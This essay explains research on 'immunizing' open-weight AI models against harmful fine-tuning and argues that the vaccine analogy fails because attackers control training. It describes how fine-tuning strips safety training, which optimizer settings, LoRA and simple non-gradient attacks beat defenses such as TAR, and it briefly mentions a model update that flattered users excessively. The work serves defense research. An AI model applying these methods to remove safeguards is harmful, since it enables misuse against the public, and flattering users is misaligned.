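# Attacker control of training and the limits of vaccinating AI models

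## What does it mean to vaccinate a model?

Model immunization is a family of techniques for protecting AI models against misuse. Before releasing a model, a developer alters it so that anyone who later trains it for a harmful purpose either fails or needs far more resources to succeed. Since 2023, researchers have described this work in medical terms, such as "immunizing" a model, "immunization conditions" and, in one case, a "vaccine." The comparison is weak because a vaccinated person brings their own immune system to every later infection, while someone who has downloaded a model decides how to train it and can overwrite the weights that hold the defense. How much this matters depends on who runs the training after the developer has finished, and researchers who use the medical terms have made different assumptions about that.

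### What a vaccine does in the body

A pathogen is a bacterium, virus, parasite or fungus that can cause disease. A part of it called the antigen prompts the immune system to make antibodies, each of which recognizes one specific antigen. This takes time on first exposure, and the person can fall ill in the meantime. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *How do vaccines work?* that the body also makes memory cells, which outlive the infection and produce antibodies much faster the next time they encounter the pathogen.

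A vaccine brings the body to that state without the illness. It contains a weakened or inactive part of the pathogen, or instructions for the body to make the antigen, and the immune system responds much as it would to the pathogen itself. The protection is fairly narrow, since antibodies against one pathogen rarely work against another unless the two are closely related. According to WHO, no single vaccine protects completely.

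The contents of a vaccine may be long gone by the time a real infection arrives, but the immune memory remains. *Perspectives on the Development of Immune Memory Associated with Vaccination* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it lasts for years to decades. When the pathogen returns, long-lived plasma cells in places such as the bone marrow release antibodies at once. Memory B cells then multiply and respond to the original pathogen and its variants. The vaccinated body therefore produces a new response when it is infected, and some of that response is specific to the pathogen it meets. The result depends heavily on the person, and He and colleagues note that vaccination often fails to produce effective memory in older people.

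### Weights, fine-tuning and how people misuse it

A language model or an image generator is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine which output follows from which input. Training sets those numbers. A program runs a batch of examples through the model, computes a loss, which is a measure of how far the output lies from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the weights and L for the loss, the simplest version of one training step is

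$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here ∇L, the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step at each update. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. The formula lowers whatever loss the trainer chooses, on whatever data the trainer supplies, whether the trainer's purpose is good or bad.

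Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text or images, a stage called pretraining. A chat model then goes through safety training, in which the developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines to help with tasks such as a phishing campaign. Safety training is one case of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. Fine-tuning takes little compute because the model already has most of the ability that the new task needs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes even less, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra numbers to add to them.

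People outside the company can fine-tune a model in two ways. If the model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters and change them. If the company keeps the weights private, it may still offer a fine-tuning API, a service in which customers supply the data and the company trains and hosts the model.

Since safety training is only fine-tuning, more fine-tuning can undo it. Harmful fine-tuning means either undoing safety training in this way or teaching the model a harmful capability that it did not have. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) collects the early evidence, nearly all of it from 2023. Yang and colleagues stripped the safeguards from eight models with 100 question-and-answer pairs. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to bring refusal rates close to zero in a series of Llama 2 models, Meta's open-weight chat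 models from 2023. Two other groups removed the safeguards of GPT-4, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, with as few as 15 harmful examples.

When Rosati and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2024, they found 267 language models for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many of these models were for role-play, fiction or research, and they found none that had been openly trained for fraud or other crime. The search is therefore better evidence of demand for models without safeguards than of harm. Their argument for working on the problem doesn't depend on evidence of harm, because if anyone can cheaply remove a model's safe behavior, that behavior is weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

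Tamper resistance is the general term for how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights, through fine-tuning or otherwise. Immunization aims to make harmful fine-tuning fail or require substantial resources, while still allowing harmless fine-tuning to work.

### From self-destruction to immunity

The idea of vaccinating a model predates the medical terms for it. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) took the image in the title of *Self-Destructing Models* from mechanisms that stop an adversary from putting a tool to harmful use. They reviewed the available ways of controlling a model (export controls, licenses, vetted access and safety filters) and concluded that each becomes much less effective once the weights are circulating. Meta, for example, restricted access to its first Llama model, but somebody leaked it on BitTorrent.

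Henderson and colleagues assumed a worst-case adversary, who holds the weights and searches through a whole set of training procedures for the one that works best. They proposed "task blocking", which aims to make learning the harmful task require so much data or computing that the adversary might as well begin with an untrained model. They measured this as the best performance on the harmful task that the adversary can reach from the released weights with a given number of examples, minus the best performance from random weights. For a perfectly blocked model, the difference is zero or less. In one test, they tried to prevent a tiny language model from learning to identify a person's gender from a short biography, while keeping its ability to identify the person's profession. The simulated adversary tried 50 training configurations and did about as well as with random weights. The test was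 a first step on a toy problem, and they warned readers against over-confidence in the mechanism.

A year later, *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) wrote of "immunizing" a model, at first in quotation marks. The paper dealt with image generators, which a user can fine-tune on a few pictures to copy a living artist's style or to bring back content that the developer had erased. With earlier defenses such as Glaze and MIST, artists altered their pictures imperceptibly so that a model trained on them would learn the wrong style. Each artist had to do this before publishing their work, and Zheng and Yeh wanted the model's publisher to take on the task of protection instead. Before releasing the model, the publisher uses their method to search for weights that are a poor starting point for learning the unwanted concept. The attacker does all the training after that, as in the work on self-destructing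 models.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) has the most medical name of these methods and assumes the least hostile setting, in which a company sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, some of them harmful, and the company fine-tunes a model on them, hosts the result on its own servers and may be liable for what the model produces. The customer controls only the data, while the company chooses the objective, the optimizer and its settings, the starting weights and the stopping point. During safety training, the method exposes the model to a bounded disturbance of the kind that harmful data will later cause. The name fits fairly well, because the company that vaccinates the model also runs its later training and hosts it.

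Rosati and colleagues then tried to define a successful defense in two settings. In the "white box" setting, the attacker has the weights, through open release or theft, and can change anything, including the architecture and the loss. In the "black box" setting, the attacker can only fine-tune the model through an API that the defender runs. They were mainly concerned with the white-box setting, where the defender's last chance to act is before release. They preferred the term "immunization" to "self-destruction" because some defenders will want people to be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, and some may need it to keep working after an attack.

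*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same vocabulary and the harder assumption. It traces the field back to task blocking, and its threat model assumes that after release the defender can no longer influence how anyone accesses, modifies or trains the model. Of the works above, only *Vaccine* assumes that the provider keeps full control of the later training.

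### Four conditions for an immunized model

Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who has a dataset of harmful examples, $D_{\text{harmful}}$, and a budget that covers a limited number of training steps but not training a comparable model from scratch. $M_{\theta[t]}$ is the ordinary model after t steps of training, and $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ is the immunized one. A function f measures how harmful the model's output is, and the defender sets a threshold φ, the most harm they will accept. Another function, g, measures how well the model performs on harmless tasks.

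A hypothetical model called Heron, with made-up numbers, illustrates the formulas. Heron's developer tests it with 200 requests for help in making poisons. Before any attack, Heron answers 3 percent of them, and the developer is prepared to accept 10 percent. Here f is the share of requests that Heron answers, and φ is 10 percent.

The condition of resistance comes in two strengths. Strong resistance means that no amount of harmful fine-tuning succeeds:

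$$\forall t \in T:\quad f(M^*_{\theta[t]},\, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

In words, harmfulness stays at or below the threshold at every step t, however long the attacker goes on. Weak resistance means that harmful fine-tuning succeeds only after more steps than the attacker can afford:

$$\max_{t}\; f(M^*_{\theta[t]},\, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$$

The accompanying text makes clear that this second line is meant to find the largest number of steps t for which f is still at or below φ, and to make that number as large as possible. Taken literally, the line says that the highest value of f stays under the threshold, which is the same condition as strong resistance.

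Suppose that ordinary Heron passes the 10 percent mark after 40 steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the immunized version answers 9 percent of the requests at step 2,500 and 12 percent at step 2,600. The immunized version has weak resistance against an attacker who can afford only 1,000 steps, but none against one who can afford 5,000. For strong resistance, it would have to stay under 10 percent however many steps the attacker ran. No experiment can run long enough to establish this, and Rosati and colleagues expect that strong resistance will need a theoretical proof. Some newer work openly aims for less than strong resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes its method, BECON, as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

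Stability requires that immunization leave the model about as useful as it was:

$$g(M^*_{\theta[0]},\, D_{\text{ref}}) - g(M_{\theta[0]},\, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx 0$$

$D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference set of harmless tasks, and the 0 in brackets stands for zero training steps, so the two versions are compared before anyone has fine-tuned either one. If Heron scores 71 percent on a general-knowledge test before immunization and 70 percent after it, the condition holds. If the score fell to 45 percent, the condition would fail, and the developer would probably not immunize the model. Rosati and colleagues add that immunization should not make the model easier to trick with prompts.

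Generalization deals with the fact that the defender will almost never have the attacker's data. Take two sets of harmful examples with no members in common:

$$D_{\text{harm}},\, D'_{\text{harm}} \subset D_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad D_{\text{harm}} \cap D'_{\text{harm}} = \varnothing$$

A defender who builds the immunization from $D_{\text{harm}}$ alone should end up with a model that also resists fine-tuning on $D'_{\text{harm}}$. If both sets come from the same kind of harm, this is in-domain generalization. Heron's developer immunized it with 600 questions about poisons, and it generalizes in-domain, since an attack with 600 other questions about poisons needs 2,400 steps. Cross-domain generalization is harder, and Heron gives way after 90 steps when the attacker switches to examples of financial fraud. Rosati and colleagues leave open how much cross-domain generalization one can reasonably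 ask for.

Trainability, the remaining condition, protects ordinary users. The immunized model should learn a harmless task about as well, and about as quickly, as the original does:

$$e^*(t_1) \approx e(t_2) \quad \text{with} \quad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

Here $e^*(t_1)$ is the lowest error that the immunized model reaches on a harmless dataset with $t_1$ steps of fine-tuning, and $e(t_2)$ is the lowest error that the original reaches with $t_2$ steps. The function g gives both numbers, so in this condition it measures error, and lower is better. Suppose a law firm wants Heron to summarize contracts. The original model reaches the error rate the firm needs in 300 steps, and the immunized one reaches it in 340. With a tolerance ε of 50 steps, the condition holds. Rosati and colleagues call the condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune for anything is still safe from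 harmful fine-tuning. They include it because people with innocent projects would otherwise have a motive to break the defense, and might pass the broken model on.

Li and colleagues list three requirements that cover nearly the same ground. Their "primary utility" is stability, and their "benign adaptability" is trainability, which they make compulsory. Their "harmful inadaptability" combines resistance and generalization, since it must hold for any feasible training strategy and for a dataset the attacker chooses. That is much more demanding than resistance to one attack the defender has tested.

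A small demonstration by Rosati and colleagues illustrates the conditions with a real model, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. They first had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and used the average, 1.22, as the threshold φ. They then immunized the model by training it toward refusals and away from harmful answers, and attacked it with 300 harmful examples in batches of four, for 75 steps. After the attack, the average was still 1.22.

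The score overstates how well the defense worked. By step 50, the immunized model answered a question about a blocked toilet with a string of disconnected short words, and a judge that rates harm will give gibberish a low score. The model also failed to learn a harmless task, and it still learned harmful behavior at learning rates higher than the one in the main test. Rosati and colleagues claim neither strong nor weak resistance for it; they meant to illustrate the measurements. The result also exposes a gap in the formulas. Stability compares the two models before any attack, so a self-destructing model, which breaks down under harmful training, can in principle satisfy all four conditions.

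### The comparison, term by term

Most of the medical terms have a counterpart in this work, though some match only loosely. The vaccine corresponds best to the simulated attacker, the fine-tuning attack that a defender runs during immunization to train the model against it. Like a weakened virus, it is a version of the threat that does no harm because the defender controls the dose. Immune memory corresponds to something more static, the particular weight values that immunization leaves in the model.

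| | Vaccination | Model immunization |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A person | The model |
| Pathogen | A virus, bacterium, parasite or fungus | Harmful training data, and the person who chooses it |
| Vaccine | A weakened or inactive part of the pathogen, or a blueprint for it | The simulated attacker |
| Immune memory | Memory cells and long-lived plasma cells | The altered values of the weights |
| Infection | The pathogen enters the body | Harmful fine-tuning |
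| Who runs the defense afterwards | The person's own immune system | ? |

The bottom right cell has no single entry because the answer depends on the threat setting, which is what the attacker can see, choose and change, and what the defender still controls.

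## What can someone who controls the training do that a pathogen cannot?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody on the defender's side takes part in the later training. Whoever downloaded the model runs it alone. The objection to the vaccine comparison starts from that fact and has five steps:

1. A vaccine changes an immune system that the host keeps, and that system responds while an infection is under way.
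2. An immunized model brings nothing to an attack except the weights it had on release.
3. A training rule determines how those weights change, and the attacker picks the rule.
4. An attacker who can afford several rules will use the one that works best.
5. Immunization therefore protects an open-weight model only if the released weights withstand harmful fine-tuning under every training rule that the attacker can afford.

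A model has no equivalent of the memory cells behind step 1. The defender can influence the attacker's training only through $\theta_0$, the weights on release, which affect the gradient. The attacker sets everything else in the update formula from the previous section.

Steps 2 to 4 alone support the conclusion, so a researcher who drops the medical vocabulary still has to address that conclusion. Step 1 explains why the vocabulary misleads: a reader who sees the word "immunized" expects something in the model to actively resist an attack. The argument does not establish whether weights of the required kind exist.

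*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) offers notation that makes step 5 more exact. An attack protocol, written $\mathcal{A}$, specifies which parameters the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule that sets the size of each step, and any random sampling. For a given protocol, the paper counts the steps until the average loss on the attack data D falls to a target ε:

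$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\{\,t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}_{D}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here "inf" picks the earliest such step, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in training, and the count is infinite if the loss never gets that low. An experiment measures this count for one protocol and one dataset. Step 5 is about the smallest count over all the protocols and datasets within the attacker's reach, which has to exceed B, the number of steps the attacker can pay for:

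$$\min_{\mathcal{A},\,D}\; \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) > B$$

Heron, the made-up model from the previous section, resisted its developer's test attack for about 2,500 steps. If an attacker has the resources to run another protocol that overcomes this resistance in 60 steps, Heron's resistance is 60 steps, and the 2,500 figure describes only the developer's test.

### What the attacker chooses

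Together, the threat models of Li and colleagues and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* let the attacker control the data, objective, optimizer, starting weights, architecture, stopping point and how the model is used at run time. Biology has counterparts for some of these choices.

Of the things an attacker controls, the training data has the closest parallel in pathogens. A strain of a pathogen can carry antigens so different from those in the vaccine that the antibodies no longer bind well, and an attacker can likewise collect harmful examples that the defender never saw. The attacker can also use the immunized model's gradients to adjust those examples until training on them works, an attack that Li and colleagues include in their tests. A pathogen cannot calculate changes in this way, because its antigens change through random mutation and selection.

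An attacker can choose any training objective that a loss can measure. A pathogen has no such choice, because natural selection favors pathogens that reproduce and spread, whatever else they do to the host. Defenders have mostly planned for one type of objective. The immunization conditions cover supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists reinforcement learning and direct editing of a model as attacks outside its framework.

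Choosing the optimizer is even further from anything a pathogen can do, because it replaces the rule by which the defended system changes. In an infection, the host's biology sets that rule, including how fast B cells multiply, which of them survive and how long they last. A virus can disturb these processes but can't replace them. An attacker who controls training chooses the optimizer, the learning rate and the batch size, and Li and colleagues found that a higher learning rate alone weakened the defenses they tested on image generators. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that anyone whose defense assumes gradient methods test it against Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

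An attacker who holds the weights can also change the model before training it, whereas a pathogen has to infect the host as it is. In a step called reparameterization, the attacker rewrites the weights so that the outputs stay the same but further training behaves differently. If the developer has also published an unimmunized version of the model, the attacker can train that instead.

An attacker who controls training can change the model's architecture by inserting new layers, removing old ones, or attaching extra parameters and training only those. A retrovirus such as HIV does something similar on a small scale. It makes a lasting change to the cells it infects by copying its genes into their DNA, but it can add only its own genes.

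The attacker also decides when training stops. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes the fine-tuning budget as under the attacker's complete control. An infection, by contrast, usually ends when the host's immune system clears the pathogen, though some viruses persist for life and others kill the host. An attacker whose training run ruins the model can also return to a copy saved before the damage, which a virus cannot do with its host.

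Finally, an attacker who holds the weights controls how the model is used at run time. Companies often place filters around a model to catch harmful requests and answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable these filters. The attacker also decides what instructions the model receives and how many answers to draw from it. Rabies is perhaps the closest natural parallel, because the virus makes infected animals more likely to bite, but it produces only that change and can't be put to other uses.

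### Moving second, failing in private and copying

Apart from these choices, the attacker also has the advantage of moving second. The defender commits to a set of weights before release, and the attacker then decides what to do, often after reading a published description of the defense. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines the same order of moves for Fawkes and LowKey, tools that slightly alter people's photos before they post them, so that a facial recognition model trained on those photos fails to recognize the person later. Once a company has collected an altered photo, the user can no longer change the alteration, and it has to work against every model that anyone ever trains on it.

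Radiya-Dixit and colleagues beat both tools in two ways. The trainer can run the public tool on other people's photos and train a model to recognize faces despite the alterations. A trainer who knows nothing about the tool can also wait for a better recognition model. Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer worked against a model published in March 2021. The researchers conclude that the two sides will not enter an arms race, because a better version of the tool can't protect photos that a company already has.

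Released weights are in the same position, except that they lose their appeal faster, which can help the defender. A face changes slowly, so a company can use old photos for years, but an old model loses much of its appeal once a better open model appears. This helps only if the newer model is better protected, and the old one can still do whatever harm it could do before.

Pathogens also adapt after vaccination, when new variants spread among vaccinated people. Immune systems then respond to the variant, and manufacturers can update the vaccine. A model's developer can respond in this way only while it keeps the weights private. Casper and colleagues illustrate both cases with OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b,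 an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Attackers can also fail in private as often as they like. A failed training run uses some computing time but leaves the original file unchanged, so the next attempt starts from the same weights. Pathogens fail far more often, but a person who fights off an infection often gains better immunity, and doctors notice outbreaks. Casper and colleagues observe that nobody can centrally monitor what people do with open weights. If 300 people each try a different training recipe with a 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The chance is lower if the same property of the weights defeats most recipes.

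An attacker who removes a model's defenses can share copies of the altered model, and whoever downloads one has no attack left to carry out. A virus also copies itself, but it has to get past the immune system of each new person it infects. A vaccine that works in 99 people out of 100 therefore still protects those 99, while an immunization that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may protect nobody if the last one uploads the result. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Not every attacker will share, though. Someone who wants a model for a private crime has good reason to keep it secret, and the next such person then has to start again.

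### Pathogens that destroy immunity

Step 1 of the argument is that the host keeps its immune system, but this is false for some infections. HIV infects and destroys helper T cells, which help B cells make antibodies and direct much of the rest of the immune response. Without treatment, the number of helper T cells falls over several years until infections that a healthy body would control become deadly.

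Measles does something narrower, reducing the antibodies a person already has against other pathogens. *Measles virus infection diminishes preexisting antibodies that offer protection from other pathogens* (Mina, Kula and colleagues, 2019) compared blood samples from 77 unvaccinated Dutch children before and about seven weeks after they caught measles, using a test that detects antibodies to thousands of fragments of different pathogens. The children lost between 11 and 73 percent of their range of antibodies, with a median of 40 percent after severe measles and 33 percent after mild measles. Children without measles kept about 90 percent over similar or longer periods. In four macaques that the researchers infected with measles, the loss lasted at least five months.

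Petrova, Sawatsky and colleagues (2019), in *Incomplete genetic reconstitution of B cell pools contributes to prolonged immunosuppression*, found a likely cause by sequencing the genes for B cell receptors, the molecules with which these cells recognize antigens. Measles had depleted groups of memory B cells that earlier infections had built up. The researchers also vaccinated ferrets against influenza and then infected them with a virus related to measles. The infection removed the immunity that the vaccine had given them, and the ferrets became more seriously ill when they caught influenza.

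Trypanosomes, the single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness, may be the most thorough case. *Trypanosomiasis-Induced B Cell Apoptosis Results in Loss of Protective Anti-Parasite Antibody Responses* (Radwanska, Guirnalda and colleagues, 2008) reported that the parasites destroy B cells and abolish the memory a vaccine has produced. *African Trypanosomosis Obliterates DTPa Vaccine-Induced Functional Memory* then tested whether curing the infection restores that memory. The researchers gave mice a combined vaccine that covers whooping cough, infected them with trypanosomes and cured them with a drug. The cured mice no longer had a protective response to whooping cough. The human evidence is thin. *Salivarian Trypanosomes Have Adopted Intricate Host-Pathogen Interaction Mechanisms That Ensure Survival* mentions only that vaccinated people with sleeping sickness had fewer antibodies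 against measles, and that the level stayed low after treatment.

These cases show that step 1 is too strong as a statement about all infections, but they only partly repair the comparison. Measles removes immune memory but leaves most people with an immune system that can rebuild it. According to the evidence gathered in *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* (2026), the infection leaves lifelong immunity to measles itself, and protection against other pathogens returns over two to three years. Mina and colleagues saw some of this rebuilding. Of 19 children whose antibodies to one common adenovirus had increased after measles, eight lived in a single postal area that accounted for only 12 of the 77 measles cases, which suggests that they had caught the adenovirus again from one another. Mina and colleagues also suggest repeating routine vaccinations after measles. It is less certain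 how well the body responds to something entirely new after measles, and *Investigating immune amnesia after measles virus infection in two West African countries*, a study protocol, proposes to measure this by vaccinating children against rabies at different times after the infection.

Mina and colleagues found no comparable loss of antibodies in young children who had received the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, although they could not rule out a small one. A vaccinated child's immune system responds to the virus early and usually stops it before it can do this damage, so the defense survives. An immunized model cannot stop training before it affects the defense, because the first step already changes the weights that hold it.

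HIV and trypanosomes are better models of an attacker with open weights because they disable the immune system more deeply. Neither has a vaccine in general use. *Salivarian Trypanosomes Have Adopted Intricate Host-Pathogen Interaction Mechanisms That Ensure Survival* lists the parasite's damage to the immune system among the main obstacles to a vaccine, along with its nearly inexhaustible supply of new surface coats. The comparison between attackers and pathogens therefore holds for pathogens like these, but it gives much less reason for confidence in immunization.

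### The attacker still has to search

A better objection concerns step 3. Someone with a copy of the weights can set any of them to any value, but they don't know which values would produce the harmful model they want. They have to search for those values, normally by training, from a starting point that the defender chose. Choosing the training rule therefore doesn't guarantee them the model they want. If the defender could make every search that the attacker has the resources to run from that point slow, the condition in step 5 would hold.

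Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, consider three ways to slow the attacker's search. The defender could place the model in a trap, a region where the loss is high but every small step raises it further. Such traps are rare in large networks and computationally intractable to find, and the attacker can escape one by adding noise to the training. The defender could instead start the model far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked well. The remaining option is to make the loss surface curve more sharply, so that large steps overshoot and the attacker has to take smaller steps and more of them.

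Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, increases the curvature without changing the model's outputs. Treating ten layers of an open model with about 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds, and the treatment provably slows ordinary training. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore the speed with an amount of work that grows only linearly with the size of the model. They therefore distinguish a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to defeat the defense and slower training helps to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers.

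The difficulty of the search is what matters, as the objection says, but this helps the defender less than it seems to because the attacker chooses how to search and may not have to search far. A model that has learned to refuse questions about poisons usually still has the knowledge to answer them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested safeguarded open models with two simple attacks that involve no gradient-based training. Success rates rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. A defense that obstructs only training does not stop such attacks. The defender's prospects are better when the attacker wants a capability that the model never had, because the attacker then has to search further.

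### Vaccines never covered every variant

Someone might also object that step 5 asks for too much, since vaccines are among the most useful things in medicine even though none protects against every variant. Di Guardo (2024) notes in *Measles Virus-Induced Immune Amnesia and SARS-CoV-2 Evolution* that variants of the virus behind COVID-19 have readily escaped immunity from vaccines and earlier infections, but in the same passage he calls mass vaccination against the disease a global success.

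The word "every" in step 5 comes from the assumption in step 4 that attackers pick the rule that works best, not from a demand for perfection. The strain a person catches depends mostly on what is circulating, so a vaccine that covers the common strains prevents most of the illness. Similarly, if attackers chose their training settings at random, a defense that held against 95 percent of settings would stop about 95 percent of attackers. But attackers who can test settings one after another will find one in the remaining 5 percent.

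The reply does hold for people who aren't looking for a weakness. Someone may erode a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it on harmless data, or may try a harmful dataset once with the default settings and give up. Resistance to the most common kinds of training is useful in these cases, much as a vaccine is, provided that the developer states which kinds were tested. Against a determined attacker, the defender can still try to make the attack require more than the attacker "can afford" (step 5). Casper and colleagues believe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defenses can at best make the work sufficiently onerous.

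## How do immunization methods try to survive an attacker's training?

A developer who cannot take part in training after release can still rehearse it beforehand. They run a harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measure how harmful the copy becomes, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Li and colleagues describe most immunization methods as min-max problems of this kind, which have the general form

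$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\,\max_{\mathcal{A}\in S}\; h\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,u(\theta)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ for the weights after an attacker runs the attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$ on them. S is the set of simulated attacks. The function h measures harmfulness after the attack, and u measures how badly the released model does on ordinary tasks, so the developer wants both to be low. The inner "max" selects the simulated attack that does the most damage, and the outer "min" is over the released weights, to find ones on which even that attack does little. λ sets how much ordinary usefulness counts.

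Suppose the developer of Heron, the made-up model, is choosing between two sets of weights. The first scores 0.10 for harm after the worst simulated attack and 0.90 for lost usefulness, and the second scores 0.40 and 0.30. With λ at 1, the totals are 1.00 and 0.70, so the developer picks the second set. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.19 and 0.43, so the developer picks the first.

The problem resembles step 5 of the argument in the previous section, except that S is far smaller than the set of attacks a real attacker has the resources to run. The developer has to think of every attack in S and spend compute running it. Developers usually simplify the inner problem too, by averaging over a few attacks instead of finding the worst one, simulating a single training step, or replacing the attack with a formula for how fast training converges.

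IMMA, Zheng and Yeh's method for image generators, is the simplest form of the nested structure. At the lower level, a simulated attacker trains the model on pictures of the unwanted concept. At the upper level, the developer changes the starting weights so that the attacker's loss is still high when that training ends. The developer computes this change by tracing gradients back through the attacker's steps. According to Li and colleagues, Zheng and Yeh showed that the protection carries over between DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, two popular ways of teaching an image generator a new concept. Zheng and Yeh both later worked on *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that the earlier results left unclear what an immunized model is and when immunization is possible.

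### TAR: fine-tuning attacks in an inner loop

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the nested design to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. To restrict a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, the developer goes through these steps:

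1. They give the model an initial safeguard by training it so that text on the subject produces random-looking numbers in its inner layers.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
3. At several points during that run, they test the copy on a separate batch of dangerous text and compute a penalty if the copy has become good at predicting it.
4. They use the penalty's gradient to update the original weights, from before the attack, and add the gradient of a second term that preserves usefulness.
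5. They discard the copy and start again from step 2, for 750 rounds.

The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

$\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the penalty after an attack, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is the dangerous text used to compute it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model's predictions and internal activity on harmless text close to what they were. The $\mathbb{E}$ means that TAR averages over simulated attacks, whereas the general formula takes the worst one. Tracing gradients back through 64 steps of training would be impractical for a model of this size, so TAR treats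 the attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applies the gradient computed at the shifted weights to the original ones.

The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues' work on self-destructing models tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell back to a low level. They kept the loss high for the whole run by instead training for high entropy at many points along the attack. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next word the same probability.

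They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, that varied the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and type of fine-tuning. They measured accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing gives 25 percent. They also used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure how much general knowledge the model lost. All figures are percentages, and those measured after an attack are averages over the attacks.

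| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The four other safeguards in the comparison all left average accuracy on the biosecurity questions at 61 percent or higher after attack, so TAR was a large improvement. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average, which is a lot for a developer who wants people to use the model.

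The biosecurity average also covers widely varying results. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30 percent or less, but six raised it above 50 percent, and the most successful reached 68 percent, almost the level of the undefended model. An attacker who can try all 26 can choose the most successful, so the highest figure matters most. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the weak spots to some unfamiliar learning rates and to parameter-efficient methods, which include LoRA.

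TAR's developers could also close a particular gap once they knew about it. An early version of TAR failed when the attacker trained the model first on harmless text and then on dangerous text, a sequence the simulated attacks had not included. Accuracy after such attacks averaged 58.7 percent. Adding a 64-step version of the sequence to the inner loop lowered that to 29.7 percent, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent.

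Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection. With 64 simulated steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 training steps in repeated runs. By 1,000 steps, the outcome depended on how the attacker's program shuffled the data.

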